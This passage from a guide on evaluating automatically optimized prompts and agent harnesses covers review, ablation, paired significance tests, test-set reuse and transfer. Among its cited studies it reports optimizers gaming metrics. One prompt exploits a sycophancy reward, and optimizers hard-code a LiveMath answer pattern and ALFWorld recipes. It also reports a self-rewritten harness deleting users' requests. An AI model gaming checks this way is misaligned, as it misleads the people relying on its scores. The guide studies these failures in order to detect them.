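The other seven are a mixed group. The two edits with too many worked examples may have been good, since the written rules allowed the optimizer three examples per round while the automatic check allowed one. The impossible case revealed a leak of stored answers rather than a fault in the prompt's wording. The report doesn't estimate how many good edits the checks rejected or how many bad ones they missed. On the largest suite, with 100 cases, the checks rejected nothing.

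A reviewer used during the search can also lose its independence. When Wahi's reviewer rejects a draft, the model that wrote it sees the objections and may try again, up to three times. Wahi points out that a draft accepted on the third attempt may simply be better at satisfying the reviewer. This is a reason to give the final reading to someone whose comments haven't shaped the drafts.

### Does strange wording matter?

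Some optimized prompts look absurd, which may tempt a reader to reject them. The best-known examples come from *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts* (Battle and Gollapudi, 2024), which studied three open-weight models that are now several generations old. Battle and Gollapudi first wrote 60 short messages by combining phrases such as "You are an expert mathematician." and "This will be fun!", and tested them on school maths problems. They then used a DSPy optimizer to have each model improve its own prompt on 10, 25, 50 or 100 problems, and scored the results on the same number of problems that the optimizer had not used.

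With 50 problems, Llama2-70B produced a prompt that asks a starship's commander to plot a course through turbulence and find the source of an anomaly. The model's answers had to begin with an entry in the captain's log. The table compares this prompt, and those from the largest searches, with using no such prompt. Every condition included worked examples and step-by-step reasoning.

| Model and number of problems | Optimized prompt, problems used in search | Optimized prompt, unseen problems | No message, same unseen problems |
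|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B, 50 (starship) | 66% | 52% | 60% |
| Llama2-70B, 100 | 61% | 60% | 63% |
| Llama2-13B, 100 | 40% | 46% | 47% |
| Mistral-7B, 100 | 43% | 39% | 35% |

With 100 problems, accuracy on unseen problems was close to accuracy in the search, or higher, so in that sense the prompts carried over. But on unseen problems, optimized prompts did better than no message in only three of the study's 12 comparisons, tied in three and did worse in six. With the starship prompt, the model solved 26 of 50 problems, and with the empty prompt it solved 30. That difference is too small to prove that the starship prompt did harm, but it is not evidence of a benefit either.

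Battle and Gollapudi nevertheless conclude that optimized prompts perform and generalize better than hand-written ones. They compare averages over both sets of problems, including the set the optimizer had used. In eight of the 12 comparisons, the hand-written message they chose had the highest score of all 60 on the supposedly unseen problems. They had probably selected it by that score, which would give the hand-written messages an advantage too.

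Strange wording partly reflects how an optimizer searches. *BayesPrompt* (2026) found that gradient-based methods starting from random text produced mostly gibberish with stray symbols and mixed languages, while a sampling method produced readable prompts. It therefore makes sense to find out what an odd passage does rather than reject the prompt for oddness alone. GEPA's search for harmful prompts found trivia about honey and dolphins that looked no worse than the starship but ruined the model's accuracy.

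### How to review a prompt

The review can start with a program that compares the winning prompt with the seed prompt line by line and marks additions, deletions and moves. The reviewer should be able to explain each deletion, especially if it removes a rule that the examples rarely test. A second program can look for copied text, though it won't catch a close paraphrase. Wahi's rules reject any added passage that shares about ten consecutive words with a feedback example, or that contains a name or number found in only one example.

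Next, someone who knows the task reads each rule and applies Wahi's test of whether it would still be correct if every example were replaced. The rule "Refunds are available for 30 days" passes if the 30 days come from the shop's policy, but fails if the optimizer inferred them from three failed messages. Only someone who knows the policy can tell which is the case, and a prompt engineer may not know it.

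The order of the rules matters too. In one of Wahi's suites, an agent without file access kept trying to open a file because of an emphatic instruction to read one first. An override placed below that instruction fixed two of the four stuck cases. All four passed after the optimizer moved the override to the top and labelled it as taking priority. The optimizer made both changes at once, so either could have been responsible, but a reader who finds a new rule below an older one it contradicts shouldn't assume that the model will follow the new one.

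Finally, the shop should run the prompt on a few dozen messages and pass the replies through the software that will receive them. Han and Kim found that replies can routinely break a format instruction even when the prompt still contains it.

### Deleting one passage at a time

The simplest way to test a passage whose purpose is unclear is to remove it, run the shortened prompt on the same examples and compare the results. Removing either good advice or an exploit of the metric lowers the score, so someone also has to judge the outputs by the real goal, without knowing which version produced them.

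| Metric without the passage | Quality judged by people | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | Useful advice |
| Falls | Stays the same or rises | An exploit |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | Padding, or a rule for a rare case |
| Stays the same or rises | Falls | A safeguard that the metric ignores |

Biddulph and Carroll automated part of this with a method that removes whatever doesn't contribute to the reward. It cut most of the rules about bold text, greetings and paragraph order from the sycophancy prompt, but kept the instructions for telling trusting users from skeptical ones. The shortened prompt still contained the exploit, which was now much easier to see. The method would also remove the shop's rule about gas smells, so a person should approve each cut.

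Two passages may do the same job, so that deleting either one changes nothing but deleting both hurts performance. It is safer to make one cut at a time and test each new cut on the shortened prompt. Passages can also work only in combination, as leftover jargon might with a worked example, and single deletions can miss that.

Small effects are hard to measure this way. With 100 messages, if removing a passage changes the result on 10% of them, the standard error of the difference is √(0.1/100), or about 3 points. Among 12 deletions that make no real difference, the best-looking one will seem to improve the score by 4 or 5 points on average, depending on how correlated their errors are. Testing all 12 takes 1,200 runs, plus 100 for the full prompt.

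This is also why the shop must not use its final test set to decide what to delete. Choosing the shortened prompt that scores best is another round of selection, so the reported gain would include the 4 or 5 points of luck. Reading the test outputs to decide which passage to cut would also leak information from the test set.

The selection set is available, but testing deletions on it favours the full prompt. The optimizer chose that prompt partly because it scored well on those examples by chance, so a deletion may appear harmful when it only removes some of that chance advantage. A separate review set avoids this bias and saves the test set for the final prompt. The shop can label 100 more messages in an afternoon and use them to test all the deletions.

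## Measuring the gain on unused examples

Once the shop has settled on a final text, it can find out how much better that text is than the seed prompt. This takes messages that played no part in the search or the review. Before scoring any of them, the shop writes down:

- the exact wording of both prompts, where the seed is the prompt it would otherwise use
- the model version, output limit, parser and metric, which must be the same for both
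- how it will count failed calls
- how many times it will run each prompt, which statistical test it will use, and how large a gain would justify switching

These choices are easy to adjust in one's favor after seeing the results. Mitra and Mahmud, for example, chose to exclude test examples that the model's provider refused to process. That is reasonable for a study of prompts, but a company whose customers would get the same refusals should count them as failures.

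Suppose the shop has labelled 200 new messages for this test. It then runs both prompts on them and counts how many only the new prompt gets right and how many only the old one gets right.

| | New prompt right | New prompt wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Seed right | 132 | 12 (broken) |
| Seed wrong | 22 (fixed) | 34 |

The seed got 144 right (72%) and the new prompt 154 (77%), a gain of 5 points. With b messages fixed, c broken and n in total, the earlier formula for the standard error of a paired gain becomes

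√( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

The standard error here is √33.5/200, or 2.9 points. The 95% interval, the gain plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from −0.7 to +10.7 points. If the shop had ignored the pairing and treated 72% and 77% as scores from two separate sets, the standard error would have been 4.4 points.

The exact McNemar test computes the probability that 34 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 22 to 12, in either direction. This probability is 12%, so the result is not significant at the usual 5% level. A split of 24 to 10, a gain of 7 points, would have been significant.

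The new prompt may still be better. Five points remains the best single estimate of the gain, and the data fit a gain of 10 points better than a loss of one. If the new prompt costs about the same to run and the 12 broken messages look harmless, using it is reasonable. If it is much longer, or if it sends reports of dangerous products to the wrong queue, the shop should keep the seed prompt or test both prompts again on new messages.

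The two counts can also both be large when the net gain is small. The table below gives six of the nine comparisons that Mitra and Mahmud made on test examples. The last column applies the exact test to each pair of counts.

| Task and model | Fixed | Broken | Change in accuracy | Exact test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding private details, GPT-4.1 Mini | 10 | 0 | +26.3 | 0.002 |
| Following checkable instructions, GPT-4.1 Mini | 12 | 2 | +23.8 | 0.01 |
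| Six exam subjects, GPT-4.1 Mini | 17 | 8 | +2.3 | 0.11 |
| Six exam subjects, GPT-4o-mini | 31 | 23 | +2.0 | 0.34 |
| Hearsay, GPT-4.1 Mini | 7 | 6 | +2.0 | 1.00 |
| Hearsay, GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 9 | −2.0 | 1.00 |

Only the first two comparisons are significant at the 5% level, and the other three are not close. On the hearsay questions, the new prompt for GPT-4o-mini changed the outcome on a third of the examples and got one fewer right overall. Someone who had learned which answers to trust under the old prompt would have to relearn that, even though the new prompt is no more accurate.

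### Running the same prompt again

Some of the 34 changed results may have nothing to do with the wording. Many models give slightly different answers when the same prompt is rerun, even at temperature zero, the setting that removes deliberate randomness. If 10% of results flip between runs, the seed's scores from two runs on 200 messages will typically differ by about 2 points. The shop can measure this variation by running the seed twice and counting the changes.

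Most of these flips cancel out over many examples. Hu and Tang scored the 59 final prompts from their maths searches three times each on 600 problems, and a prompt's score varied by only about 0.7 points between repetitions.

In *Compile as Hypothesis*, Yang and Li (2026) found that repeated scores for an unchanged prompt stayed within 0.7 points on the same day but moved by 2.8 points between days. They also found that a commercial gateway had sent calls to a different model during an outage without notice. An owner should therefore alternate between the two prompts on the same day and save the model name returned with each reply.

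Averaging several runs per message reduces this noise, but only up to a point. With k runs of each prompt, the standard error of the gain is

√( (B + W/k) / n )

where B is how much the true difference between the prompts varies from message to message, and W is the variance that comes from rerunning them on the same message. If B is 0.10 and W is 0.07, one run on 200 messages gives a standard error of 2.9 points, five runs give 2.4, and no number of runs gets it below 2.2. A common mistake is to count five runs on 200 messages as 1,000 examples, which would make the standard error look like 1.3 points.

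### Running the search again

The test result for one prompt is weak evidence of how well the optimizer works, because another search with the same optimizer could have returned a much better or worse prompt. In Hu and Tang's searches with the 1.5B model on TREC, the true gain averaged 13.7 points with 16 selection examples, but its standard deviation across the eight searches was about 8 points. With 256 selection examples, the standard deviation was 2 points.

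Yang and Li saw more extreme variation with their own optimizer on a financial analysis task, where the starting prompt scored about 0.67 out of 1. Five searches began by applying preset rules to that prompt. Two of them ended near 0.57 and three near 0.13. A version of the optimizer that started from the unmodified prompt stayed close to the original score in all 12 runs over three tasks.

A team that plans to use one optimized prompt needs to test only that prompt on unused examples. Anyone who claims that an optimizer works should repeat the whole search several times, test each winning prompt on unused examples, and report the average and spread of the results, including the failures.

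Reporting only the best test result turns the test set into another selection set. Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, encountered this problem with StablePrompt, an optimizer that uses reinforcement learning to train the model that writes prompts. StablePrompt's published protocol takes the five prompts with the highest training reward and reports the best test score among them. Chen kept the protocol to keep the results comparable, but calls it optimistic. If the five prompts were equally good and their test scores had independent errors of 2 points, the best would look 2.3 points better than it is.

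### What 64 unused examples can correct

Even a small test can remove most of the bias from a reported gain. After 19 rounds of search, Hu and Tang scored the seed and the current prompt on examples that the search had not used for selection. They compared several estimates of the gain with the gain on 300 other held-out examples. In the table, the average error measures bias, and the typical error (root mean square) measures how far off a single estimate tends to be. All figures are in points.

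| Estimate of the gain | Average error, 16 selection examples | Typical error, 16 selection examples | Average error, 256 selection examples | Typical error, 256 selection examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection score | +10.8 | 15.5 | +1.8 | 4.7 |
| Selection score, shrunk | +0.7 | 10.7 | −1.4 | 5.3 |
| 16 unused examples | 0.0 | 10.7 | +0.1 | 12.3 |
| 64 unused examples | 0.0 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 6.7 |
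| 128 unused examples | −0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 5.1 |

For searches that used 16 examples for selection, measuring the gain on 64 unused examples removed the average bias and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. This took 128 extra model calls, a tenth of the number the search had used to score candidates. But the true gain averaged only 6.2 points, so the typical error of a single estimate was still about as large as the average gain.

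For searches with 256 selection examples, the small test was less accurate than the selection score, which had little bias left and came from four times as many examples. The bias may be larger in other searches, since it also depends on the optimizer and the number of candidates. The test set should therefore be about as large as the selection set, or larger.

A very small test set can establish little about a gain. In Wahi's largest suite, the gain of 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases was a net improvement of two cases. Wahi doesn't report how many cases were fixed and how many were broken, but even with the most favorable split, two fixed and none broken, the confidence interval runs from about −3 to +24 points. With four fixed and two broken, it would run from about −14 to +35.

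The test on the 19 held-out cases is weak, because a useless edit that changed the result on 15% of cases at random would still gain two or more of them about 18% of the time. The similar gain of 11.1 points on the 81 development cases adds little, because the system kept or reversed each edit according to its score on those same cases. The held-out result does make a severe loss unlikely, which fits Wahi's description of small held-out sets as smoke alarms.

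### Consulting the test set more than once

Suppose the new prompt fails the shop's test, so the shop keeps running new searches and testing each winner on the same 200 messages until one passes. If none of ten prompts is truly better than the seed, each has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better in a two-sided test. The chance that at least one does is as high as 22% if their errors are independent. The passing prompt's measured gain will also be too high, for the same reason that a selection score is.

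This can happen even if no one reads a test message. The developer can use the score alone to decide what to try next, so each search can build on whatever happened to suit those 200 messages. Statisticians call this adaptive data analysis and have proposed several ways to control it.

In *The Reusable Holdout*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) give the analyst access to the test data only through a program. When the analyst requests a score, the program compares the development score with the test score. If the two are close, it returns the development score, which reveals almost nothing about the test set. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the test score with random noise added and deducts from a fixed budget. With a large enough test set, the answers stay close to the truth over a very large number of requests, even when each request depends on earlier answers, but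 this guarantee ends when the budget runs out.

This is impractical with a few hundred examples. A prompt's score on 200 messages has a sampling error of about 3 points, so the threshold has to be well above that, and a gain of 5 points could fall below it. Prompt optimizers also routinely inflate development scores, which would use up the budget quickly.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, solve a narrower problem, the public ranking in a machine-learning competition. The ranking changes only when a new entry beats the best previous score by more than a set step. Otherwise, the entrant sees the old best score again and learns nothing from small differences. For k entries and n test examples, the error in the best reported score is, up to a constant, at most

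( ln(kn) / n )^(1/3)

The number of entries has little effect on the error bound, but the cube root makes the bound large for small test sets. With 200 examples, 1/n^(1/3) is 0.17, or 17 points, before the logarithm makes it larger. Blum and Hardt also describe a version that sets the step from the data, at one standard error of the paired difference. On 200 messages, that step would be about 3 points. A shop could sensibly adopt this version as a habit, though it doesn't guarantee 3-point precision.

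SIREN, from *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* by Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), applies directly to prompt search. According to Hu and Tang, it estimates how much reusing benchmark examples inflates a result, and gives valid inference for the whole procedure of tuning a prompt and then deploying it. It relies on held-out splits, a fixed shortlist of candidates and a stabilized way of choosing among them. A team could meet the shortlist condition by naming its finalists in advance. However, splitting a few hundred examples would make the scores on each part noisy, and the guarantee doesn't hold if the team keeps adding new prompts after seeing earlier scores.

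At this scale, a simpler rule works. The shop sets a maximum number of prompts to test, say five, and divides the 5% level by that number. A colleague runs each test and reports only "pass" or "fail", and the shop stops at the first pass. Every earlier result was a "fail", so the test messages can't have influenced which prompt came next. The chance of passing any useless prompt therefore stays below 5% overall. Each test is only slightly stricter. With 34 changed messages, a prompt now needs a split of 25 to 9 instead of 24 to 10. The rule no longer works if the developer sees the scores or reads the messages that a prompt got wrong.

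Even under this rule, the passing prompt's measured gain is somewhat too high, because only prompts with high scores pass. A shop that receives new messages every week can avoid both problems by labelling a new test set for each prompt it tests.

### How often the gain survives

Published gains on unused examples range from zero to more than 20 points. In Mitra and Mahmud's experiments, validation accuracy rose in 12 of the 17 runs that returned an edited prompt. Test accuracy also rose in nine of those 12 and fell by one example in each of the other three.

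*A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht, 2026) reports a test close to the shop's, with 200 unused questions on each of six tasks. GPT-4o-mini answered the questions and rewrote the prompts. The optimizer had 100, 200 or 300 examples, half for finding failures and half for selection, and ran for at most three rounds. The optimized prompts averaged between 74.0% and 74.3%, while the plain prompt averaged 74.5%. Of the 18 optimized prompts, six scored higher than the plain one, one tied and 11 scored lower, all by 3 points or less.

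Differences that small are too small to distinguish from noise on any single task. Krazius and colleagues ran exact tests only between the best and second-best methods on each task, and found no significant differences. Only one of those tests, on yes-or-no reading questions, compared the plain prompt (90.0%) with an optimized one (89.5%). But there is no sign across the six tasks together that this optimizer helped.

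Yang and Li compared four families of optimizer, including GEPA and ESPO, on eight tasks. They found no significant gain with qwen3.8-flash, a model that reasons before answering. On the financial task, GEPA's prompt scored 0.0024 higher than the starting prompt.

For the three business tasks, this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the standard test set had only 20 cases. If answers are scored as right or wrong, a prompt that fixed five of the 20 cases and broke none would still not be statistically significant at the 5% level. The financial score gives partial credit, which usually makes it less noisy. But Yang and Li treat differences of up to 0.01 as noise because reruns on the same cases vary by about that much. That variation doesn't measure how the result would change with 20 different cases. Their larger tests are more convincing. On 190 difficult science questions, five methods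 scored between 85.3% and 86.8%, and GEPA accepted no revisions in 28 rounds.

Other studies found substantial gains. Chen tested optimizers on six benchmarks with Qwen3-8B, a much weaker model.

| Benchmark | Starting prompts | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, multi-document questions | 40.3% | 58.7% | 63.3% |
| HoVer, checking claims against documents | 33.7% | 44.0% | 53.3% |
| AIME, competition maths | 47.3% | 58.0% | 59.3% |
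| LiveBench, maths | 65.0% | 67.5% | 70.6% |
| PUPA, hiding private details | 81.6% | 78.7% | 87.6% |
| IFBench, following checkable instructions | 38.6% | 38.6% | 40.7% |
| Average | 51.1% | 57.6% | 62.5% |

GEPA's average gain of 11.4 points is too large and too consistent to be due to chance in the test. But a GEPA variant that merges prompts reduced the IFBench score from 38.6% to 29.1%.

Chen mainly asked whether gains like these require such elaborate optimizers. The paper compared them with a simple search in which a model sees a few random examples, writes a new prompt, and keeps that prompt if it scores higher than the best so far on a fixed validation subset. The model never reads its failures or revises an earlier prompt. On GPT-4.1 Mini, this search matched GEPA's average of 61.1%, used 55% fewer scored runs, and cost about a third less. GEPA did better on multi-document questions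 and some of the maths, while the simple search did better on instructions and privacy.

The tie is based on a single search per task. Chen also gave the simple search a much larger budget on HoVer after a short run did poorly, which makes the comparison less even. Still, an optimizer can find a prompt that does well on unused examples by trying many reasonable wordings and keeping the best, without learning much from its mistakes.

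### Overfitting or nothing left to improve

A gain near zero on unused examples can mean that the optimizer overfitted, that the seed prompt left nothing to improve, or that the search missed a better prompt. The selection scores help distinguish these cases. If they rose sharply and the test score didn't, the search overfitted. If neither moved, there was little overfitting, but it remains unclear whether a better prompt exists.

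Overfitting can also occur when there is little room for improvement. In Hu and Tang's GEPA runs on school maths problems, the model already answered 95% correctly with the seed prompt, so it could gain at most 5 points. With 16 validation examples, GEPA reported a gain of 6.2 points for prompts that were 0.9 points worse. When they restarted GEPA from its own best prompts on TREC and Banking77, again with 16 validation examples, it reported further gains of 25 points on each, but the true gains were 1.6 points on TREC and 4.1 on Banking77.

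A better prompt won't necessarily raise a low score. Yang and Li distinguish three reasons for a model's errors: it lacks the knowledge, it runs out of output space, or it misunderstands the required format or procedure. They argue that prompt optimization can fix only the last. When they capped replies at 150 tokens, all six methods scored at the bottom of the scale. On very hard expert questions, where the model initially scored about 10%, GEPA added rules about chemical notation and physics approximations to the prompt, but the test score did not improve.

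The boundary is not that strict. A prompt can ask for shorter answers, and GEPA's prompt for MATH-500 recovered answers that the model had failed to produce within its token limit. But the model can't apply a return policy it has never seen unless someone puts the policy in the prompt.

In the study by Krazius and colleagues, the seed prompt did leave room for improvement. When they added the five most similar solved examples from a pool of 300 to each question, average accuracy rose from 74.5% to 78.3%, and accuracy on elementary maths rose from 54.5% to 66.0%. The optimizer had access to as many examples but produced no such gain, possibly because it had to preserve the output format. The maths prompt told the model to give only the answer option, which left it no space to write out its working.

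The shop can run a similar check before starting a search. It reads the seed's errors on the development messages and sets aside those caused by wrong labels or by facts missing from the prompt. The remaining errors are a rough limit on what better wording could gain. If the seed gets 72% right and half of its errors come from wrong labels or missing facts, that limit is 14 points. The shop can also try a few worked examples or a stronger model on the same messages. If neither helps, the labels are the next thing to examine.

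## Testing on different inputs and after release

The shop's 200 test messages came through the same website as the development messages, and the same staff labelled them. A good score on them shows that the new prompt's gain doesn't depend on the particular messages in the development set. The gain can still depend on something all the messages share, such as the website's form, a labelling habit, or a flaw in how the dataset was built. If that feature later disappears, the gain can disappear too, and no test set from the same source would have revealed the risk.

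### A game player that stopped using its model

In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) found an extreme case in ALFWorld, a collection of text games in which an agent does household tasks, such as heating a tomato and putting it on a table. They used Meta-Harness, an optimizer in which a coding agent reads the records of earlier attempts and rewrites the prompt text and the rest of the harness, including the code that decides when to call the language model. The tiny Qwen3.5-0.8B played the games, and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote the harness.

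The small model won none of the 50 games used in the search with the seed harness, while the agent won all 50 with the final harness. The harness had grown from 66 lines of code to 503, and it no longer called the model. It matched each task against fixed sentence templates, looked up the likely places for 47 kinds of object, and followed set recipes that used the fridge for cooling, the microwave for heating, and the sink for cleaning.

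This program also won 93.3% of 120 held-out games. Ding and colleagues had tried to make those games different from the 50 search games. Three types of task that were absent from the search accounted for 75 of them, and another 20 took place in bedrooms, which were also new. But the same simulator produced every game, with the same objects, commands and sentence patterns. The program also contained the cooling recipe even though none of the 50 search games involved cooling anything. Ding and colleagues suggest that the stronger model may already have known this popular benchmark and written its knowledge into the code.

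Whether this is overfitting depends on the goal. If the goal is only to win ALFWorld games, a program that wins 93% of them with no model to pay for is excellent. But the score is weak evidence of a better household agent, since the templates may fail when a task is worded differently.

A shortcut like this can also be written as ordinary prompt text. LiveMath is a set of multiple-choice questions about research-level mathematics. In 21 of the 35 search questions, one option reads "one of the remaining options is correct, but a stronger result can be proven", and it is always the right answer. The same option appears in 53 of the 124 test questions and is right in all of them. Three optimizers found the pattern. Meta-Harness wrote code that picks the option whenever it appears, SkillOpt made it the default choice in its skill file, and AHE, another optimizer of whole harnesses, added a rule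 to the system prompt.

With the code that Meta-Harness wrote for the smallest model, the agent answered all 53 of those test questions correctly but only 22 of the other 71 (31%). The overall test score of 60% does not show this difference. Splitting saved test results by a suspicious feature takes no model calls, so the shop could compare its prompt's accuracy on messages with and without the words "Form B".

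### How to divide up a gain

Ding and colleagues' method compares the seed harness and the optimized one with two further versions. The "scaled seed" is the seed harness with as much computation per task as the optimized one uses, for example through extra attempts. The "neutralized" version is the optimized harness with every detected shortcut switched off. The total gain is then a sum of three differences:

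optimized − seed = (optimized − neutralized) + (scaled seed − seed) + (neutralized − scaled seed)

The first difference measures overfitting, the second measures extra computation, and the third is whatever remains. A language-model agent looks for the shortcuts and proposes how to match the computation, and a person reviews both.

One of their results makes a good worked example. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix bugs in open-source Python projects, Meta-Harness helped a small Qwen model solve 13 more of the 48 search tasks. The published percentages divide the 13 as follows:

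- Three came from extra computation, because the seed harness solved three more tasks with three attempts each instead of two.
- Three came from a warning against large patches, which triggered at 12 added lines or 8 deleted ones. Small fixes happen to be common in this benchmark, but elsewhere the warning could make an agent cut down a correct patch.
- Seven remained. They came from changes such as telling the agent when an edit had not altered any file, which could help in any project.

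Ding and colleagues applied the method to 25 combinations of optimizer, model and benchmark, 21 of which showed a significant gain in the search. Across those 21, overfitting explained an average of 54% of the gain and extra computation 14%. Overfitting explained an average of 85% of the gain in the 13 results from ALFWorld and LiveMath but only 3% in the other eight, so a different selection of benchmarks would have given a very different overall average.

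The method can miss shortcuts, so the share of the gain it attributes to overfitting is a minimum, and the remainder is the most that could be general improvement. For two other Qwen models on SWE-bench Verified, the audit found no shortcut and no extra computation, so the whole gain counted as remainder. Both harnesses nevertheless did worse than the seed on held-out tasks.

Choosing the final harness on a separate selection set helped somewhat. It raised Meta-Harness's average test score by 8.0 points on ALFWorld and 8.5 on SWE-bench Verified, but by only 0.8 on LiveMath, where the selection questions are constructed the same way as the rest. Across the 16 Meta-Harness searches, it improved the test result in ten and worsened it in six.

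### Gains on tasks the optimizer never used

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found almost no transfer to new tasks on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an agent carries out through a computer's command line. They divided version 2.1 into 45 search tasks, 10 selection tasks and 34 test tasks, and let AHE rewrite the harness for three models. The test score rose by 1.2 points with Claude Opus 4.6, stayed the same with GPT-5.4 and fell by 1.4 points with GPT-5.4 mini. The average was 63.2% before and after, although with 34 test tasks and two runs of each, they could have missed a real gain of several points.

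The same study shows why the effect of extra computation should be measured separately. The unmodified harness solved an average of 82.0% of the tasks when the agent could use each task's tests to pick the best of five attempts. The rewritten harness solved 69.7% in one attempt and 79.0% within five.

The study did find large gains in long games. On the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, whose rules the player has to discover, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed harness and 77.5 when it could keep revising the harness. But the agent revised the harness separately for each game, using the same game that counted towards its score. The gain is therefore evidence of adaptation to individual games, and the study did not test the revised harnesses on other games.

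In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) studied what happens when new tasks arrive after the first search. All three work at RELAI, whose optimizer, RELAI-VCL, was one of those compared. RELAI-VCL rejects any edit that breaks a task the agent could already solve. Each optimizer first worked on 12 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, and the researchers then tested the optimized agent on those 12 plus 10 new ones. They ran every task twice. They report percentages for the 12 and for all 22, so the results on the new tasks can be calculated by subtraction.

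| Agent | Successful runs on the 12 search tasks (of 24) | Successful runs on the 10 new tasks (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 15 | 10 |
| GEPA, prompt only | 17 | 7 |
| Meta-Harness | 16 | 14 |
| RELAI-VCL | 19 | 13 |

GEPA's prompt did better than the seed prompt on the old tasks and worse on the new ones. A difference of three runs in 20 is weak evidence, but overfitting is plausible because the prompt had grown from 5 lines to 103, mostly lessons listed under the names of individual tasks. Wang and colleagues credit RELAI-VCL with the strongest transfer because it had the best score on all 22 tasks. On the new tasks alone, Meta-Harness was one run ahead. Its first edit was a general repair to how the harness detects that a command has finished and handles malformed tool calls.

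Other studies report clear gains on unseen tasks. *Harness Compass* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified for the search and the other 450 for the test. With GPT-5.4, the held-out score rose from 51.6% to 60.4%, a gain too large to be chance on 450 tasks. AHE reached 54.7% from the same starting score. HarnessCompass bans any edit that mentions a particular task, test or private function name, and its instructions include checking whether the edit would still help with an unfamiliar software library. With this ban alone, the held-out score was 58.4%.

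Adding the agent's own complaints about its harness raised the score on the search tasks from 62% to 66% but lowered the held-out score to 55.8%. The last component, which merges useful edits to the code with useful edits to the instructions, raised the held-out score to 60.4%. These figures come from one search per version. The random split also put tasks from the same software projects in both the search and held-out sets (Django alone supplies 231 of the 500 tasks), so the test measures transfer to new bugs more than to new projects.

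*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) mixed tasks from five benchmarks in every round so that each edit would have to suit several kinds of work. Each model rewrote its own harness, starting from 49 lines of code. On held-out tasks from the same benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 5.0 points and GLM-5.3 gained 5.3, with confidence intervals above zero. GLM-5.3-Flash gained 1.9, which could be noise, and GPT-5.6 Luna lost 9.2. Luna had added code that deleted old conversation history, including information it still needed. This made its runs longer, which Luna misidentified as useless repetition, and it cut the history further. In tasks that involve a user, the code also deleted the user's requests.

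Xu also tested GPT-5.6 Sol's harness on five benchmarks that were not used in the search. The average score rose by 12.5 points, but nearly all of this came from one benchmark, BrowseComp-Plus, where the score went from 34% to 90%. The seed harness passed every command's output to the model in full, and on 65 tasks an output exceeded the model's input limit and ended the run. The new harness truncated long outputs and solved 57 of those 65 tasks. On the other four benchmarks, the average gain was 1.6 points, with an interval that includes zero.

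Differences in the starting point and the kind of edit may explain much of the disagreement between these studies. Xu's seed lacked basic protections, and HarnessCompass started with only a shell and a short prompt. Adding a missing basic function helps on almost any task, while a lesson drawn from one failure may not. But AHE also started from a bare harness in the Terminal-Bench study and gained nothing there, so a weak start doesn't guarantee transfer. Most of the gains also come from changes to code and tools, which are only indirect evidence about prompts because they can do things a prompt can't, such as stop an oversized output from reaching the model.

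### Why a good seed is harder to improve

Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TransHarness*, offer a formula that also applies to prompts. Suppose the seed succeeds on a share p of the new tasks. The revised version fixes a share r of the seed's failures and breaks a share q of its successes. The gain is then

(1 − p)r − pq

If the seed prompt is right half the time, a revision helps whenever r, the share of the seed's failures it fixes, is larger than q, the share of the seed's successes it breaks. At the shop's 72% accuracy, q has to be below 0.28/0.72 = 0.39 times r. A revision that fixes 30% of the failures will therefore do harm overall if it breaks more than 12% of the successes.

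Xia and colleagues ran Meta-Harness on 100 programming tasks from one benchmark and tested the result on another, DeepSWE v1.1, where the seed already succeeded 73.2% of the time. The score rose by 2.0 points on the 100 tasks used in the search and fell by 4.1 points on DeepSWE. On DeepSWE, 12.7% of runs changed from failure to success and 16.8% changed from success to failure. Even an unchanged agent would show some changes in both directions between runs, so the effect should be judged by the difference between the two figures.

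Their own optimizer, TransHarness, fixed 13.0% and broke 9.7%, for a gain of 3.2 points (95% interval −2.4 to +8.8). An interval of similar width around Meta-Harness's loss would also include zero. When TransHarness used 25 or 50 tasks instead of 100, the version it produced scored below the seed. The 50-task version fixed more failures than the 100-task one but broke far more successes.

### Changing the model

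A new model is another change in conditions, often one the prompt's owner didn't choose. A 2023 comparison with PE2, an early prompt optimizer, found that prompts optimized for one model did not reliably carry over to others. Those models are long out of date, but the reason still applies. An optimizer writes rules to correct one model's mistakes, which another model may not make.

In a more recent test from the HarnessCompass study, Zhang and colleagues took the harness they had optimized with GPT-5.4 and ran it unchanged with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The score on the 450 held-out tasks rose from 70.2% to 73.6%, a gain of 3.4 points, which is less than half the 8.8-point gain with GPT-5.4. If 15% of the tasks changed result, the standard error would be 1.8 points, which would put the gain near the usual threshold for statistical significance. The test also involved a harness with new tools and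 models from two companies, so it does not show what happens to an optimized prompt when a provider replaces one version of a model with the next.

An owner can check whether an optimized prompt still helps by running both it and the seed on the new model. Suppose the shop's seed scores 72% and its optimized prompt 77% on the old model, and they score 82% and 81% on the new one. Someone who tracks only the optimized prompt sees a four-point improvement and keeps it. Comparing it with the seed shows that it no longer helps, and if it is longer than the seed, the shop pays for the extra text on every call.

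### A stress set of rare and later inputs

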